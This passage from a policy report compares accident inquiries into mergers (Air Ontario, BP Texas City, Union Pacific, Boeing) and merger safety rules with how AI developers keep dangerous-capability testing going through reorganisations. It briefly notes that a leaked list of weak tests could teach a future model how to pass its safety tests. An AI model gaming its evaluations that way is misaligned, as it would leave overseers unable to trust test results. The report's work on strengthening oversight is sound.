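The coal mines seem closest to the position of AI developers, which are also under pressure to produce more. Much of developers' safety testing concerns events that are unlikely in any one release. Shareholders can see how many models a company ships and how well they sell, but not whether its testers skipped a difficult experiment. Meta and Google are listed companies, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public when several of its senior people left in July 2026.

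The nuclear result would be more encouraging, but it depends on the owner losing production time when something fails. This sometimes happens in AI, as when OpenAI paused some of its training partly because of the Hugging Face breach, though that pause was voluntary. More often the incentive runs the other way. Good maintenance keeps a reactor running, whereas a good safety test may delay a launch, and a model with an undiscovered dangerous ability earns as much as a safe one.

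The comparison with coal has limits. Gilje and Wittry studied the effect of being publicly listed, and an AI developer sold by one private company to another might not change in the same way. Miners also face the danger themselves and can refuse to go underground, while most people a dangerous model could hurt have no say in its release. Federal inspectors also recorded small violations at the mines. Without a similar record for AI developers, outsiders would have trouble noticing if a new owner dropped tests for unlikely dangers, especially in a year when a competitor was ahead.

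## Accident inquiries that examined a merger

Unlike statistics on mines and power plants, official inquiries can sometimes show how a decision at head office led to a particular death, because investigators obtain internal documents and question the people involved. Critics have blamed mergers for accidents at Air Ontario, BP, Union Pacific and Boeing, but the evidence is much stronger in some cases than in others.

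### Dryden, 1989

On March 10, 1989, an Air Ontario F-28 jet crashed shortly after takeoff from Dryden, Ontario, killing 24 of the 69 people on board. Snow had collected on the wings during the stop, and the captain took off without having it removed. Moshansky (1992), the judge who led the public inquiry, examined the airline as well as the captain's decision. He gave a whole volume of the report to the company, including its corporate history and the merger that created it.

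Austin Airways and Air Ontario Limited merged in 1987, after a change of ownership gave Air Canada control. Austin Airways had flown mainly to remote northern communities, where pilots were used to improvising, while Air Ontario Limited had run scheduled flights in the south. The captain of the Dryden flight came from one of the old airlines and the first officer from the other.

The immediate problem at Dryden was a broken auxiliary power unit, the small engine that starts the main ones. The airport had no other equipment that could start them, so the pilots left one engine running while they took on fuel. The airline did not allow de-icing with an engine running. To de-ice the wings, the captain would have had to shut that engine down with no way to restart it, stranding a full load of passengers.

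The merger helped put the pilots in that position. The F-28, the company's first jet, arrived about a year after the merger, while managers were still combining two operations and several senior flight posts were changing hands. Air Ontario had no F-28 manual of its own. Some of its pilots used Piedmont's manual and others used USAir's, and those two airlines were also merging. Both pilots on the flight had flown the F-28 for less than 100 hours. The dispatchers, who had little training, sent an aircraft that needed ground equipment to restart its engines to an airport that had none.

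The regulator, Transport Canada, audited Air Ontario in 1988 but did not examine its F-28 operation, which was an obvious place to look because the airline had recently merged and the aircraft type was new to it. Air Canada did not hold Air Ontario, its new subsidiary, to its own operating standards.

Other causes had little to do with the merger. A flight attendant and two off-duty airline pilots in the cabin noticed the snow, but none of them told the captain. Deference to the cockpit was common throughout the industry. Canada was also deregulating air travel, which gave its inspectors more work than they could handle. Moshansky held the captain responsible for the decision to take off, but concluded that the aviation system had failed to give him the support he needed to make a better one.

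The merger therefore explains the poor preparation for the F-28 fairly well, but explains the take-off only indirectly. A captain at an established airline with one good manual could also have misjudged the snow, but would probably have had an easier choice. Moshansky made 191 recommendations, according to Transport Canada's *Final response to the Commission of Inquiry into the Air Ontario Crash* (1995).

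### Texas City, 2005

BP acquired its Texas City refinery when it merged with Amoco in 1999. On March 23, 2005, operators restarting a unit there overfilled a tall distillation tower, partly because the instruments measuring the liquid level were faulty. Hot liquid overflowed into a blowdown drum, a vessel meant to catch such releases, and then into the open air, where its vapour exploded. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigated, reported that all the dead were in or near trailers, some as close as 121 feet from the drum.

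The refinery was in poor condition before BP owned it. The drum dated from the 1950s, and maintenance spending had fallen through the 1990s under Amoco, as Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal probe cites budget cuts for BP plant blast* reported. Soon after the merger, BP's chief executive ordered a 25% cut in fixed spending at all its refineries. In late 2004, BP's refinery executives set a "challenge" to cut the 2005 budget by another 25%. Making both cuts in full to the same budget would have left about 56% of the original money (0.75 × 0.75).

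EHS Today's *Anatomy of a Tragedy* reports that the cuts left Texas City with fewer operators and training staff, a smaller training budget and deteriorating equipment. Concern about cost also blocked attempts to replace the drum. With fewer operators and trainers, fewer people knew how the unit behaved during a start-up, when it is hardest to control.

Amoco had a central group for process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases, which reported to a senior vice president. After the merger, BP also dismantled this group and spread its work across the company. The Chemical Safety Board concluded that the process safety function became weaker and no longer reported to the refinery's top executives. This is the easiest change in the Texas City case to attribute to the merger, because BP removed a structure that Amoco had in place.

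A panel led by the former US secretary of state James Baker found no evidence that BP had deliberately skimped on safety to save money, while the Chemical Safety Board blamed "drastic cost-cutting", according to CNN Money's *Safety panel slams BP over refinery blast* (2007). BP's spokesperson pointed out that the company's own investigation had not listed budget decisions among the root causes (EHS Today). The panel's finding concerned BP's intentions and the board's concerned the effects of its cuts, so both can be true.

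By 2002 an internal BP report had linked cost reductions to the decay of the Texas City refinery. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *CSB Investigation of BP Texas City Refinery Disaster Continues* reports that company documents from 2002 to 2005 showed BP knew of significant safety problems at Texas City and 34 other business units. Dittrick (2007), in *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*, reported that internal audits had already found many of the failings behind the explosion. Some of these warnings reached executives, who did not do enough about them.

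Four of BP's five US refineries had come from its mergers with Amoco and ARCO (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, 2005), but the Baker panel criticised process safety at all five, including the one that BP already owned. This suggests that BP's management was more to blame than Amoco's neglect. However, the panel did not inspect other companies' refineries in the same way, so some of the weaknesses may have been common in the industry.

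### Union Pacific, 1997

Union Pacific merged with another large US railway, Southern Pacific, in 1996. Between June 22 and August 31, 1997, five major collisions on its lines killed five employees and two trespassers. Four more employees had died in rail yards since January. The Federal Railroad Administration, the federal rail regulator, sent as many as 80 inspectors and published their findings in *Union Pacific Railroad Safety Assurance and Compliance Program*.

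The inspectors found exhausted crews. Some had only eight to ten hours off at home but 30 to 48 hours off at distant terminals. Crew members said they could get a day off only by lying about being sick. On one roster of 31 people, 18 were on sick leave. One crew finished a 12-hour shift ten miles from its home terminal and then waited ten hours for a ride. The office that assigned crews had been having "growing pains" since the merger.

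Dispatchers, who direct trains by radio and computer, were overworked and undertrained. Managers often trained new dispatchers on the quieter shifts and then counted them as qualified for the busiest. Seven of the 43 dispatching positions accounted for 52% of the rule violations, more than five times as many per position as the other 36. When inspectors asked about a speed limit on one stretch of track, officials took over an hour to determine whether it existed.

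The regulator judged that the two railways' different cultures "play a key role" in these problems. In a proposed rule, later adopted, on safety plans for large rail mergers, it also blamed the rise in accidents on management decisions after the merger (Federal Railroad Administration and Surface Transportation Board, *Regulations on Safety Integration Plans Governing Railroad Consolidations, Mergers, Acquisitions of Control*, 1998). Union Pacific had cut at least 1,500 jobs, paid experienced Southern Pacific staff to leave, and sent its own crews onto lines whose operating rules they had not learned.

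This is plausible, but investigations of individual collisions support it less clearly. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined the worst of these collisions, which killed four people at Devine, Texas. A dispatcher had cleared a southbound train but forgot to read out the condition on the computer screen that it wait for a northbound train to arrive. The conductor repeated the incomplete order, the dispatcher approved it, and the trains met head-on. The dispatcher had worked on that territory for ten months and showed no sign of fatigue.

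NTSB's *Collision and Derailment of Union Pacific Railroad Freight Trains* (1998) blamed the lack of workload policies and safe procedures at Union Pacific, and weak federal standards for dispatching. Its statement of probable cause did not name the merger. Over seven months, four dispatchers had left out all or part of the same kind of condition on five occasions, and three of the four had trained within the year before the crash. About 30% of dispatching violations occurred in the first hour of an eight-hour shift, compared with the 12.5% expected if violations were spread evenly. The Devine dispatcher made the mistake within ten minutes of starting a shift.

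Traffic on the dispatcher's main line had been rising for years, from an average of 6.47 trains a day in the first half of 1991 to 10.8 in the first half of 1996, before the merger. It reached 12.5 in the first half of 1997, so about 72% of the increase since 1991 came before the merger. But the average yearly rise also nearly doubled, from about 0.87 trains a day to 1.7, and the merger may have contributed to that.

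Union Pacific could also have learned from a very similar collision in Montana in 1991. The railway involved afterward reprogrammed its computers so that a dispatcher had to fill in each detail as the crew read it back. Union Pacific relied on the dispatcher to listen carefully, a weakness unrelated to the merger.

Fatigue played a part in the second fatal collision, near Delia, Kansas. NTSB's *Collision between Union Pacific Freight Trains MKSNP-01 and ZSEME-29 near Delia, Kansas* (1999) concludes that the engineer had probably fallen asleep. The engineer had just had 17 days of leave and had slept for about ten hours the previous night, but had been awake for 18 hours by the time of the crash, at 2:15 a.m. The conductor had spent the last 20 minutes before the crash in the lavatory. This was not the kind of fatigue one might expect from the inspectors' account, and a railway that had never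 merged could easily have had the same accident.

There are two reasons for caution about the regulator's explanation. First, the regulator had some interest in emphasising what the company had done, because it was arguing for a new rule on mergers and the NTSB had criticised its supervision of dispatchers. Second, it had no audit from before the merger for comparison. Its routine inspections had not recorded the dispatching problems, but they had probably missed problems that were already there. *Testimony of Jolene M. Molitoris* (Molitoris, 1998), given to Congress by the agency's head, describes pressures across the whole industry, with freight traffic up by more than 30% since 1990 and about half as many employees as in 1980.

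Even so, the merger probably made safety worse. Job cuts and buyouts removed experienced people just as traffic was growing and two systems had to be combined. The NTSB announced a public hearing on Union Pacific's safety problems "since its merger" (NTSB, 1998).

### Boeing and McDonnell Douglas

The best-known claim of this kind is about Boeing, and it is also the hardest to test. Boeing merged with a rival aircraft maker, McDonnell Douglas, in August 1997. Former Boeing engineers and several journalists say McDonnell Douglas executives then turned a company run by engineers into one run for its shareholders. Jerry Useem made a version of this argument in The Atlantic in 2019. He put much of the blame on Boeing's 2001 move of its headquarters from Seattle to Chicago, far from the people who designed its aircraft.

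Harry Stonecipher, who came from McDonnell Douglas and later ran Boeing, told the Chicago Tribune in 2004 that the change in Boeing's culture was intentional, meant to make the company operate like a business instead of a great engineering firm. His statement is good evidence that the culture changed, but not that the change made aircraft less safe.

Official reviews mostly deal with events after the merger. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, a committee of the US House of Representatives blamed pressure to meet production targets, faulty design assumptions, concealment, and a system in which Boeing employees did safety work on behalf of the federal regulator. The merger was not one of the committee's main themes. In 2024 a panel of experts appointed by the regulator found a gap between what Boeing's senior managers said about safety and what other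 employees experienced. The panel was reviewing how the company worked at the time, so the origins of those practices were outside its review.

Boeing launched the 737 MAX 14 years after the merger, under heavy pressure from a new Airbus model. Much else had changed by then, including the rules on delegating safety checks to manufacturers. Boeing also had serious trouble before McDonnell Douglas managers could have had much influence. In October 1997, two months after the merger, it had to halt its 737 and 747 assembly lines because it had tried to increase production too quickly. The merger may well have weakened Boeing's safety culture, but no official inquiry has established that it did, and a gradual change over 20 years would be very difficult to prove.

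### Hindsight and selection

An accident inquiry works backwards from a disaster, so it doesn't examine the mergers that went well. Suppose five of 100 mergers end in disaster, and investigators find deep staff cuts in four of the five. This would suggest that deep cuts raise the risk of disaster only if they were less common among the other 95 mergers.

| | If 40 mergers had deep cuts | If 80 mergers had deep cuts |
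|---|---|---|
| Disasters after deep cuts | 4 of 40 (10%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |
| Disasters without deep cuts | 1 of 60 (1.7%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |

Disasters are six times as common after deep cuts in the first case, while the cuts make no difference in the second. The five inquiries would have the same findings in both cases because investigators see only the disasters. Telling the cases apart therefore also requires the averages for accidents and injuries after mergers.

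Hindsight causes a different problem. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that knowing how an event ended makes people think the ending was easier to predict. BP's 2002 audit looks like an obvious warning now, but the company's executives received it along with many other reports, most of which were not followed by a disaster. To judge the executives fairly, one would need to know how many of those were equally alarming.

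Knowing the story can also affect how people interpret accident figures. In their 1998 proposal, the two rail regulators described a smaller merger. Wisconsin Central had bought a neighbouring railway and then used managers to fill in for missing workers. The regulators called its accident rate "static", although it had fallen 24%, from 13.79 to 10.54 per million train miles. They may have had good reason to expect a larger fall, but a reader who believed that mergers were safe could have used the same figures as proof of success.

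Inquiries are much more reliable about what happened inside a company. After the Dryden crash, Air Ontario's flight safety officer interviewed five of its F-28 pilots, who later waived confidentiality so that the commission could use their interviews. Few statistical studies have comparable evidence. An inquiry can show that a warning existed, who received it and what they did next, though it can't show how often mergers lead to accidents.

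### How memory, escalation and rigour failed

Burlington Northern and the Santa Fe railway merged in 1995 to form BNSF, which told staff to identify each train by the letters "BNSF" and its locomotive's number. Each railway's numbering had been safe before the merger, but locomotives from the two old fleets could have the same number, so a dispatcher might confuse two trains. The railways' computer systems were also incompatible and produced inaccurate lists of the cars in each train. An AI developer could cause similar confusion if two merged teams used the same name for different versions of a test.

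But a company can also lose safety knowledge without merging. Union Pacific sent its crews a good handbook on fatigue in 1990 but kept no record of who received it. One of the engineers in the Delia collision seven years later had never heard of the handbook.

Warnings failed at different points. At Dryden, the people who saw the snow said nothing. At BNSF, field staff knew that an emergency braking device often did not work on trains crossing a mountain pass in California, but nobody told top management. A train derailed there in February 1996, four months after the merger, and two crew members died. The faulty use of the device began at one of the old companies, which had never made sure that crews could operate it. A hotline might have helped BNSF. At BP the warnings did reach executives, and the company needed somebody with the power to insist on repairs. A developer that only makes it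 easier for testers to report problems will not have fixed the kind of failure BP had.

Many Union Pacific employees believed that the railway's president cared about safety but that subordinates kept the president from learning the true state of the company. Union Pacific responded by having its chief safety officer report directly to the president. BP, by contrast, had moved process safety further from top management.

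Weak safety checks may be the most relevant failure for AI developers, because they are hard to see for outsiders who rely on a company's own figures. Some Union Pacific supervisors who were short of time recorded safety tests they had never carried out. The railway's own auditors found one fault in 15 dispatching orders, while federal inspectors found more than 20 in six of the same orders.

BP's managers mistook an improving personal injury rate for a sign that the refineries were safe from explosions, according to the Baker panel's report, which Izundu quotes. An AI safety team could make a similar error if it saw its model refuse a growing share of harmful requests in ordinary use and concluded that the model was safe, without testing what a skilled attacker could get from it.

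## Safety rules for mergers and what AI law requires

Regulators in aviation, rail and nuclear power ask companies to show in advance how they will stay safe during a merger or reorganisation. AI developers have no general duty of this kind, although new rules in California, New York and the European Union cover parts of it.

### How airlines merge

A US airline needs an operating certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). When two airlines merge, the FAA takes them through a six-phase process, and each keeps flying under its own certificate until the merged company earns a single one. Crews can therefore rely on procedures that already work while managers write the new ones. The FAA grants the single certificate once the airlines have settled all open issues and one management team controls the whole operation.

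Merging airlines can hold a single certificate before they have finished combining. The FAA's *Proving Test Guidance for Mergers* (2017), a one-year notice to inspectors, told merging airlines to list in a transition plan which staff, aircraft and procedures would stay separate afterwards, and what would keep them apart. A dispatcher from one airline could not dispatch the other's aircraft until the merged company had passed proving tests, which check how the company controls its flights as well as how well the crews fly. The FAA saw "no value" in running the tests before the two operations had actually combined, because the airline would be testing an arrangement it was about to abandon. One major airline asked to skip the tests, citing its long experience. The FAA refused because the airline had not shown that it would be equally safe without them.

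Transport Canada's *Air Operator Merger or Take-Over Procedures* (2004) follows a similar sequence but is more explicit about time pressure, warning that an unrealistic deadline "could compromise safety". Key managers must be in their jobs before the first meeting with the regulator, and the new company does not automatically inherit permissions that one of the old airlines held. The checklist of manuals to combine includes de-icing procedures, which mattered so much in the Dryden crash.

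Alaska and Hawaiian received their single certificate just over a year after they combined, according to Alaska Airlines. Airways reported that the process took thousands of hours.

After a merger, the FAA may evaluate the airline in depth, but it doesn't have to. *FAA Oversight Is Not Keeping Pace With the Changes*, a government audit of how the agency oversees regional airlines, some of which had merged, found that its process for identifying periods of transition and growth was ineffective in key areas. Inspectors found the risk tools confusing, and were reluctant to use the one for financial trouble because they didn't know how to judge an airline's finances. The FAA accepted all ten recommendations. In February 2026, Newsday carried an Associated Press report on another audit, which found that understaffing and high turnover at the FAA had hindered its oversight of maintenance at United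 Airlines.

### Safety plans for merging railways

In 2002, the US Federal Railroad Administration and Surface Transportation Board adopted a safety rule for rail mergers in response to the troubled mergers of the 1990s, including Union Pacific's. When one of the largest railways combines its operations with another large or medium-sized one, the companies must file a Safety Integration Plan within 60 days of applying to merge.

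The plan has to describe how the railways differ and how they will reconcile their operating rules, step by step, with a budget and a timetable. It covers training, dispatching, hazardous materials and the compatibility of computer systems, among other subjects. Three of its requirements would be especially useful at an AI developer:

- The companies must describe how their cultures differ in each area of safety, and how those differences lead to different working practices.
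- They must give current and planned staff numbers for each type of job that the merger affects, including the managers who oversee safety.
- They must state how they decide the workload of each dispatcher.

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) approves the plan if it gives "reasonable assurance of safety at every step". The Surface Transportation Board decides on the merger itself. The railway must then follow the plan until it has finished combining the two operations, and each day of a violation counts as a separate offence. The FRA reports to the Board on progress for up to five years. Railways that say they won't combine operations need no plan unless the FRA asks for one, which is a gap in the rules.

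Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern are now going through this process. Their *Safety Integration Plan* (2026) runs to more than 160 pages and spreads the work over the three years after approval. The two dispatching centres would at first stay independent and use their own software, and the company would keep affected jobs until it had finished combining the work they support. The railways expect to create more than twice as many jobs covered by the rule as they eliminate, and to keep the same number of managers overseeing safety.

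The plan is weaker on culture. It describes at length what each company does well and says in its summary that both have strong safety cultures, but that requirement is meant to identify where the two might clash. In several areas, including training and track maintenance, the railways expect to adopt Union Pacific's system with some improvements from Norfolk Southern. That system may be better, but adopting it means thousands of Norfolk Southern staff will have to relearn routine work, and Haas and colleagues found that hospital staff made mistakes while doing so.

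The review is slow. The railways announced the deal in July 2025, and the Board rejected their first application as incomplete in January 2026. It accepted a revised one in May but paused the case to ask for more information on nine subjects, according to the Surface Transportation Board's *STB Accepts UP-NS Merger Application for Consideration* (2026). The safety plan was not one of them. The Board restarted the case in August, and Franz (2026) expects a ruling in late summer 2027 at the earliest. An AI developer releasing a flagship model every eight weeks would release at least 13 between the deal's announcement and that ruling. Money is less of an obstacle for companies of this size, since Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern (2026) plan to invest about $2 billion in the whole integration.

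### Nuclear sites, chemical plants and hospitals

Airline and rail rules apply mainly when companies combine, but Britain's nuclear rule applies to any reorganisation that could affect safety. A rule like it would also have covered OpenAI's changes. The nuclear rule, Licence Condition 36, is part of every nuclear site licence and requires the operator to keep enough money and qualified people to run the site safely. The operator must grade each proposed change to its structure or staffing by how much it could affect safety, and justify the change in writing. The Office for Nuclear Regulation can order the operator to halt a change and not resume it without the regulator's consent.

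Operators judge a change by comparing it with a "nuclear baseline", a record of the posts and skills the site needs. The comparison makes gradual losses visible. Suppose a site needs eight people who understand a reactor's cooling system and has lost one a year for three years. No single resignation looks alarming, but the baseline shows a shortage of three. An AI developer could keep the same kind of record for each of its dangerous-capability tests.

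Britain's Health and Safety Executive gives chemical companies similar advice in a short guide to organisational change and major accident hazards. Managers should plan the change, assess its risks, and monitor it after it takes effect. They list every safety task in the old organisation and identify who will do it in the new one, then work through possible accidents to see whether the new organisation could cope. The method is simple enough for a small company, and it would quickly reveal any warning that still goes to someone who has left.

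US chemical plants must review the safety effects of changes to equipment, technology and procedures before making them, a practice called management of change. After the Texas City explosion, the Chemical Safety Board recommended extending the requirement to mergers, staffing changes and budget cuts. Such a rule would have required BP to review the safety effects of breaking up Amoco's central safety group before doing so.

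Hospitals have more guides than rules. Haas's project turned its interviews into planning tools that help doctors and managers look for dangers before staff start working across sites. In England, NHS trusts that want to merge must give the national health service a plan for after the merger. Hospital guides usefully involve the people who will do the work, but a busy hospital can easily fill in the forms without changing anything.

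### Do these procedures reduce harm?

Nobody seems to have shown that any of these procedures, taken as a whole, prevents accidents. Large railways and nuclear operators change owners too rarely for a good comparison, and because the rules apply to every company of a given kind, no similar companies are left to serve as controls.

Claims of success can also come too early. Progressive Railroading's *FRA issues final rule addressing safe operations after future mergers* (2002) says that the success of the first rail safety plans, including the plan for dividing the railway Conrail between two buyers, led to an agreement between the two regulators in 1998. But the buyers did not start running their parts of Conrail until June 1999, so in 1998 the regulators could have judged the planning but not whether it prevented accidents.

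One component, the structured handover, has better evidence. Starmer and colleagues (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2014) tested a standard way of handing over patients between shifts at nine children's hospitals. Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. The rate of unpreventable harm did not change, which suggests that errors did not fall simply because patients were healthier. Handovers took about as long as before. The study had no control hospitals, and a shift change is much simpler than a merger, but the result makes it more likely that a good written handover would also help safety testers.

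The other procedures are based mostly on reasoning from past accidents. It is sensible to keep a working system until its replacement is ready, and to decide in advance who is in charge. But an AI developer that copied the whole rail process would be taking on work whose benefit nobody has measured.

### What AI rules require after a change

Three sets of rules matter most for the leading AI developers. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended in 2026 to bring it closer to California's, takes effect in January 2027. The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce that act against general-purpose models since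 August 2026. All three sets of rules commit developers to publishing or filing a safety framework, but they treat organisational change differently.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| New owner | No specific duty | Update a statement of ownership | No specific duty |
| New safety leader | Only if the framework changes materially | Same as SB 53 | Reassess the framework if the change seriously weakens it |
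| New test system | Only if the framework changes materially | Same as SB 53 | Update the model's report if earlier results become unreliable |
| Staff who report concerns | Specific protection for safety staff | General state employment law | EU whistleblower law and a promise not to retaliate |

SB 53's main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. When one of them materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. But a company can reorganise extensively without changing its framework. OpenAI's 2025 framework doesn't name a safety team, so moving the safety staff under research in July 2026 probably did not require a new version. If OpenAI rewrote the framework after the Hugging Face breach, it would have to publish the new version and explain the changes.

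SB 53 forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about how they carry out their frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. This rule might cover a company whose framework exists only on paper. If the company claimed that specialists still reviewed every model when those specialists had left, the state's attorney general could take it to court. But the attorney general would first have to find out that the claim was false, and the people most likely to know would be the specialists who had left.

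The revenue limit counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so a small developer of very powerful models can become subject to the heavier duties when a large company buys it, even if nothing else about the developer changes. A safety team that leaves a large developer for a start-up may move to a company that those duties don't cover.

New York comes closest to addressing a change of owner directly. The amended act requires large developers to tell a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services who owns them, and to keep that information current. The office would therefore learn of a takeover, but the disclosure wouldn't cover what happened to the testers. Developers must also report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in most cases in California.

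The EU code has the strongest rules on testing. A developer must reassess its framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework no longer works or that staff aren't following it. It must update its report on a model if something seriously undermines earlier test results. A faulty harness would qualify, and so might a new one that gave very different scores. The framework must also assign responsibility for each part of risk management, which makes it harder for a reorganisation to leave a job unfilled. Developers must keep detailed records of their tests and safeguards for at least ten years, which probably does more for institutional memory than anything else in the three sets of rules.

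However, the code accepts the usual comparison with an older, safe model only if the developer understands that model well enough. It assumes that developers understand their own models this well, which may no longer be true of a developer that has lost most of the people who tested the older model.

Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta's own framework lists reasons for a new or updated safety report, such as a large increase in computing power, new tools, a crossed risk threshold or a major incident. All of them concern the model and how people use it. Meta can also publish a report whenever it thinks one is appropriate, but it hasn't promised to publish one after losing its testers.

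On paper, California gives the strongest protection to staff who raise concerns. SB 53 bans retaliation against employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. They must reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public or that it has broken the act. Large developers must also offer an anonymous reporting channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates. The company must pass reports on to its officers and directors, except anyone whom the report accuses. Meta's planned channel lacks this exception. The act's protections do not cover contractors, including the staff of outside testing firms such as Irregular.

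New York has no special protection for AI staff, but its general retaliation law covers contractors and former employees who report substantial dangers to the public. EU whistleblower law is similarly broad and has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It is unclear how much the EU law helps a tester employed in San Francisco.

None of these rules would help a tester much if a new manager stopped inviting them to meetings or gave a difficult test to someone else, because the tester may have no single act of retaliation to complain about.

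### Deals that avoid merger review

US companies must notify competition authorities before large purchases of shares or assets. Hiring people doesn't count as such a purchase, and neither, usually, does a licence that leaves the seller free to license the same technology to others. A licence-and-hire deal can therefore avoid the notification and waiting period that a large purchase requires. The authorities can still investigate after the team has moved.

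Competition authorities in Europe have treated a deal as a merger even when it was not structured as an acquisition. In September 2024 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's deal with Inflection counted as a merger because Microsoft had taken on the core of the team and its know-how. It cleared the deal because it saw no realistic threat to competition. The European Commission also considered the deal a merger but dropped the case when the EU countries that had referred it withdrew their requests. Germany's competition authority reached a similar view but could not act because Inflection did too little business in Germany. In the United States, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said in January 2026 that the agency would examine whether companies were using such deals to avoid review.

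Closing this gap alone would do little for safety testing. Competition authorities ask whether a deal will raise prices, reduce choice or slow innovation, and have no obvious reason to ask who will maintain a virology test. Railways face a separate safety review because a specialist regulator has the power to demand one. Lawmakers who want a similar rule for AI could still use the British decision, which shows that a legal definition of a merger can cover the transfer of a team.

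### Measures that AI developers could adopt

A developer could adopt the most useful parts of these procedures without waiting for a law. The costs below are rough illustrations.

**A written handover of known test faults.** Testers would record which results they distrust, which prompts failed and which warnings are usually false. If each spent two hours of a 40-hour week on this, it would take 5% of the team's time. They would need to update the record as they work, because someone who resigns to join a competitor may lose access to the company's systems that day. The main objection is that a list of weak tests is dangerous if it leaks. An attacker could exploit it, lawyers could use it against the company, and a future model might learn from it how to pass the tests. The company should restrict access and keep the list out of training data, while making sure that a successor can find it.

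An AI developer could run its old and new test systems side by side, as the railways plan to do with their dispatching software. It could then compare old and new models on both harnesses, at up to twice the usual computing cost. If this added a week to testing, that would be an eighth of an eight-week release cycle. Engineers will object to maintaining software they want to get rid of, and old code can have security holes. A small company could rerun only the tests on which a model came closest to a threshold, and switch the old system off on a date set in advance.

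**A named person who can stop a release throughout the change.** Everyone should know who this is, and who takes over if that person leaves or falls ill. The salary costs little compared with possible delays. Suppose a model would earn $10 million a day and this person wrongly holds back one release in 20 for a week. The average cost per release would be

0.05 × 7 × $10 million = $3.5 million

which a large developer can easily afford. A small one might lose a customer it can't replace. The more serious objection is that executives can put pressure on one person more easily than on a committee. It would help if only the board could remove that person during the change.

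**Retention of key staff.** Kim found that 34% of acquired workers left in the first year. If five testers each had that chance of leaving, independently, the chance of keeping all five would be 0.66⁵, or about 13%. At the 12% rate for ordinary hires, it would be about 53%. A bonus of half a year's pay for five people each earning $500,000 a year would cost $1.25 million. But money may keep people who no longer care about the work, and a tester waiting for a bonus may avoid annoying the manager who approves it. The company should therefore pay it on a fixed date, whatever the tester has reported. Start-ups can't outbid Meta, so they would do better to make sure that at least two people understand each important test.

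Outside reviewers should assess a merged team once it is using its new software, because they learn little from a system that is about to change. The FAA applies the same reasoning to proving tests. The reviewers could test the team on old models with known faults. Integration can take years, so a developer also needs a short check within the first few months. Specialist reviewers are scarce and expensive, will see commercial secrets, and may miss the same problems as the testers if they once worked together. Small firms could share a reviewer, but the reviewer's mistakes could then affect all of them, as happened to Irregular's customers.

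If lawmakers made any of this compulsory, they would have to decide what triggers the duty. A rule limited to mergers would miss team moves, internal reorganisations and many licence-and-hire deals. A better trigger might be the loss of a certain share of a developer's safety testers, say a quarter within six months, for whatever reason. At a start-up with four testers, a single resignation would meet that threshold, so the rule would also need a minimum number of departures or a much simpler procedure for small teams. Britain's nuclear rule could serve as a model, since it lets operators deal with minor changes quickly and reserves detailed review for changes that could do the most harm.
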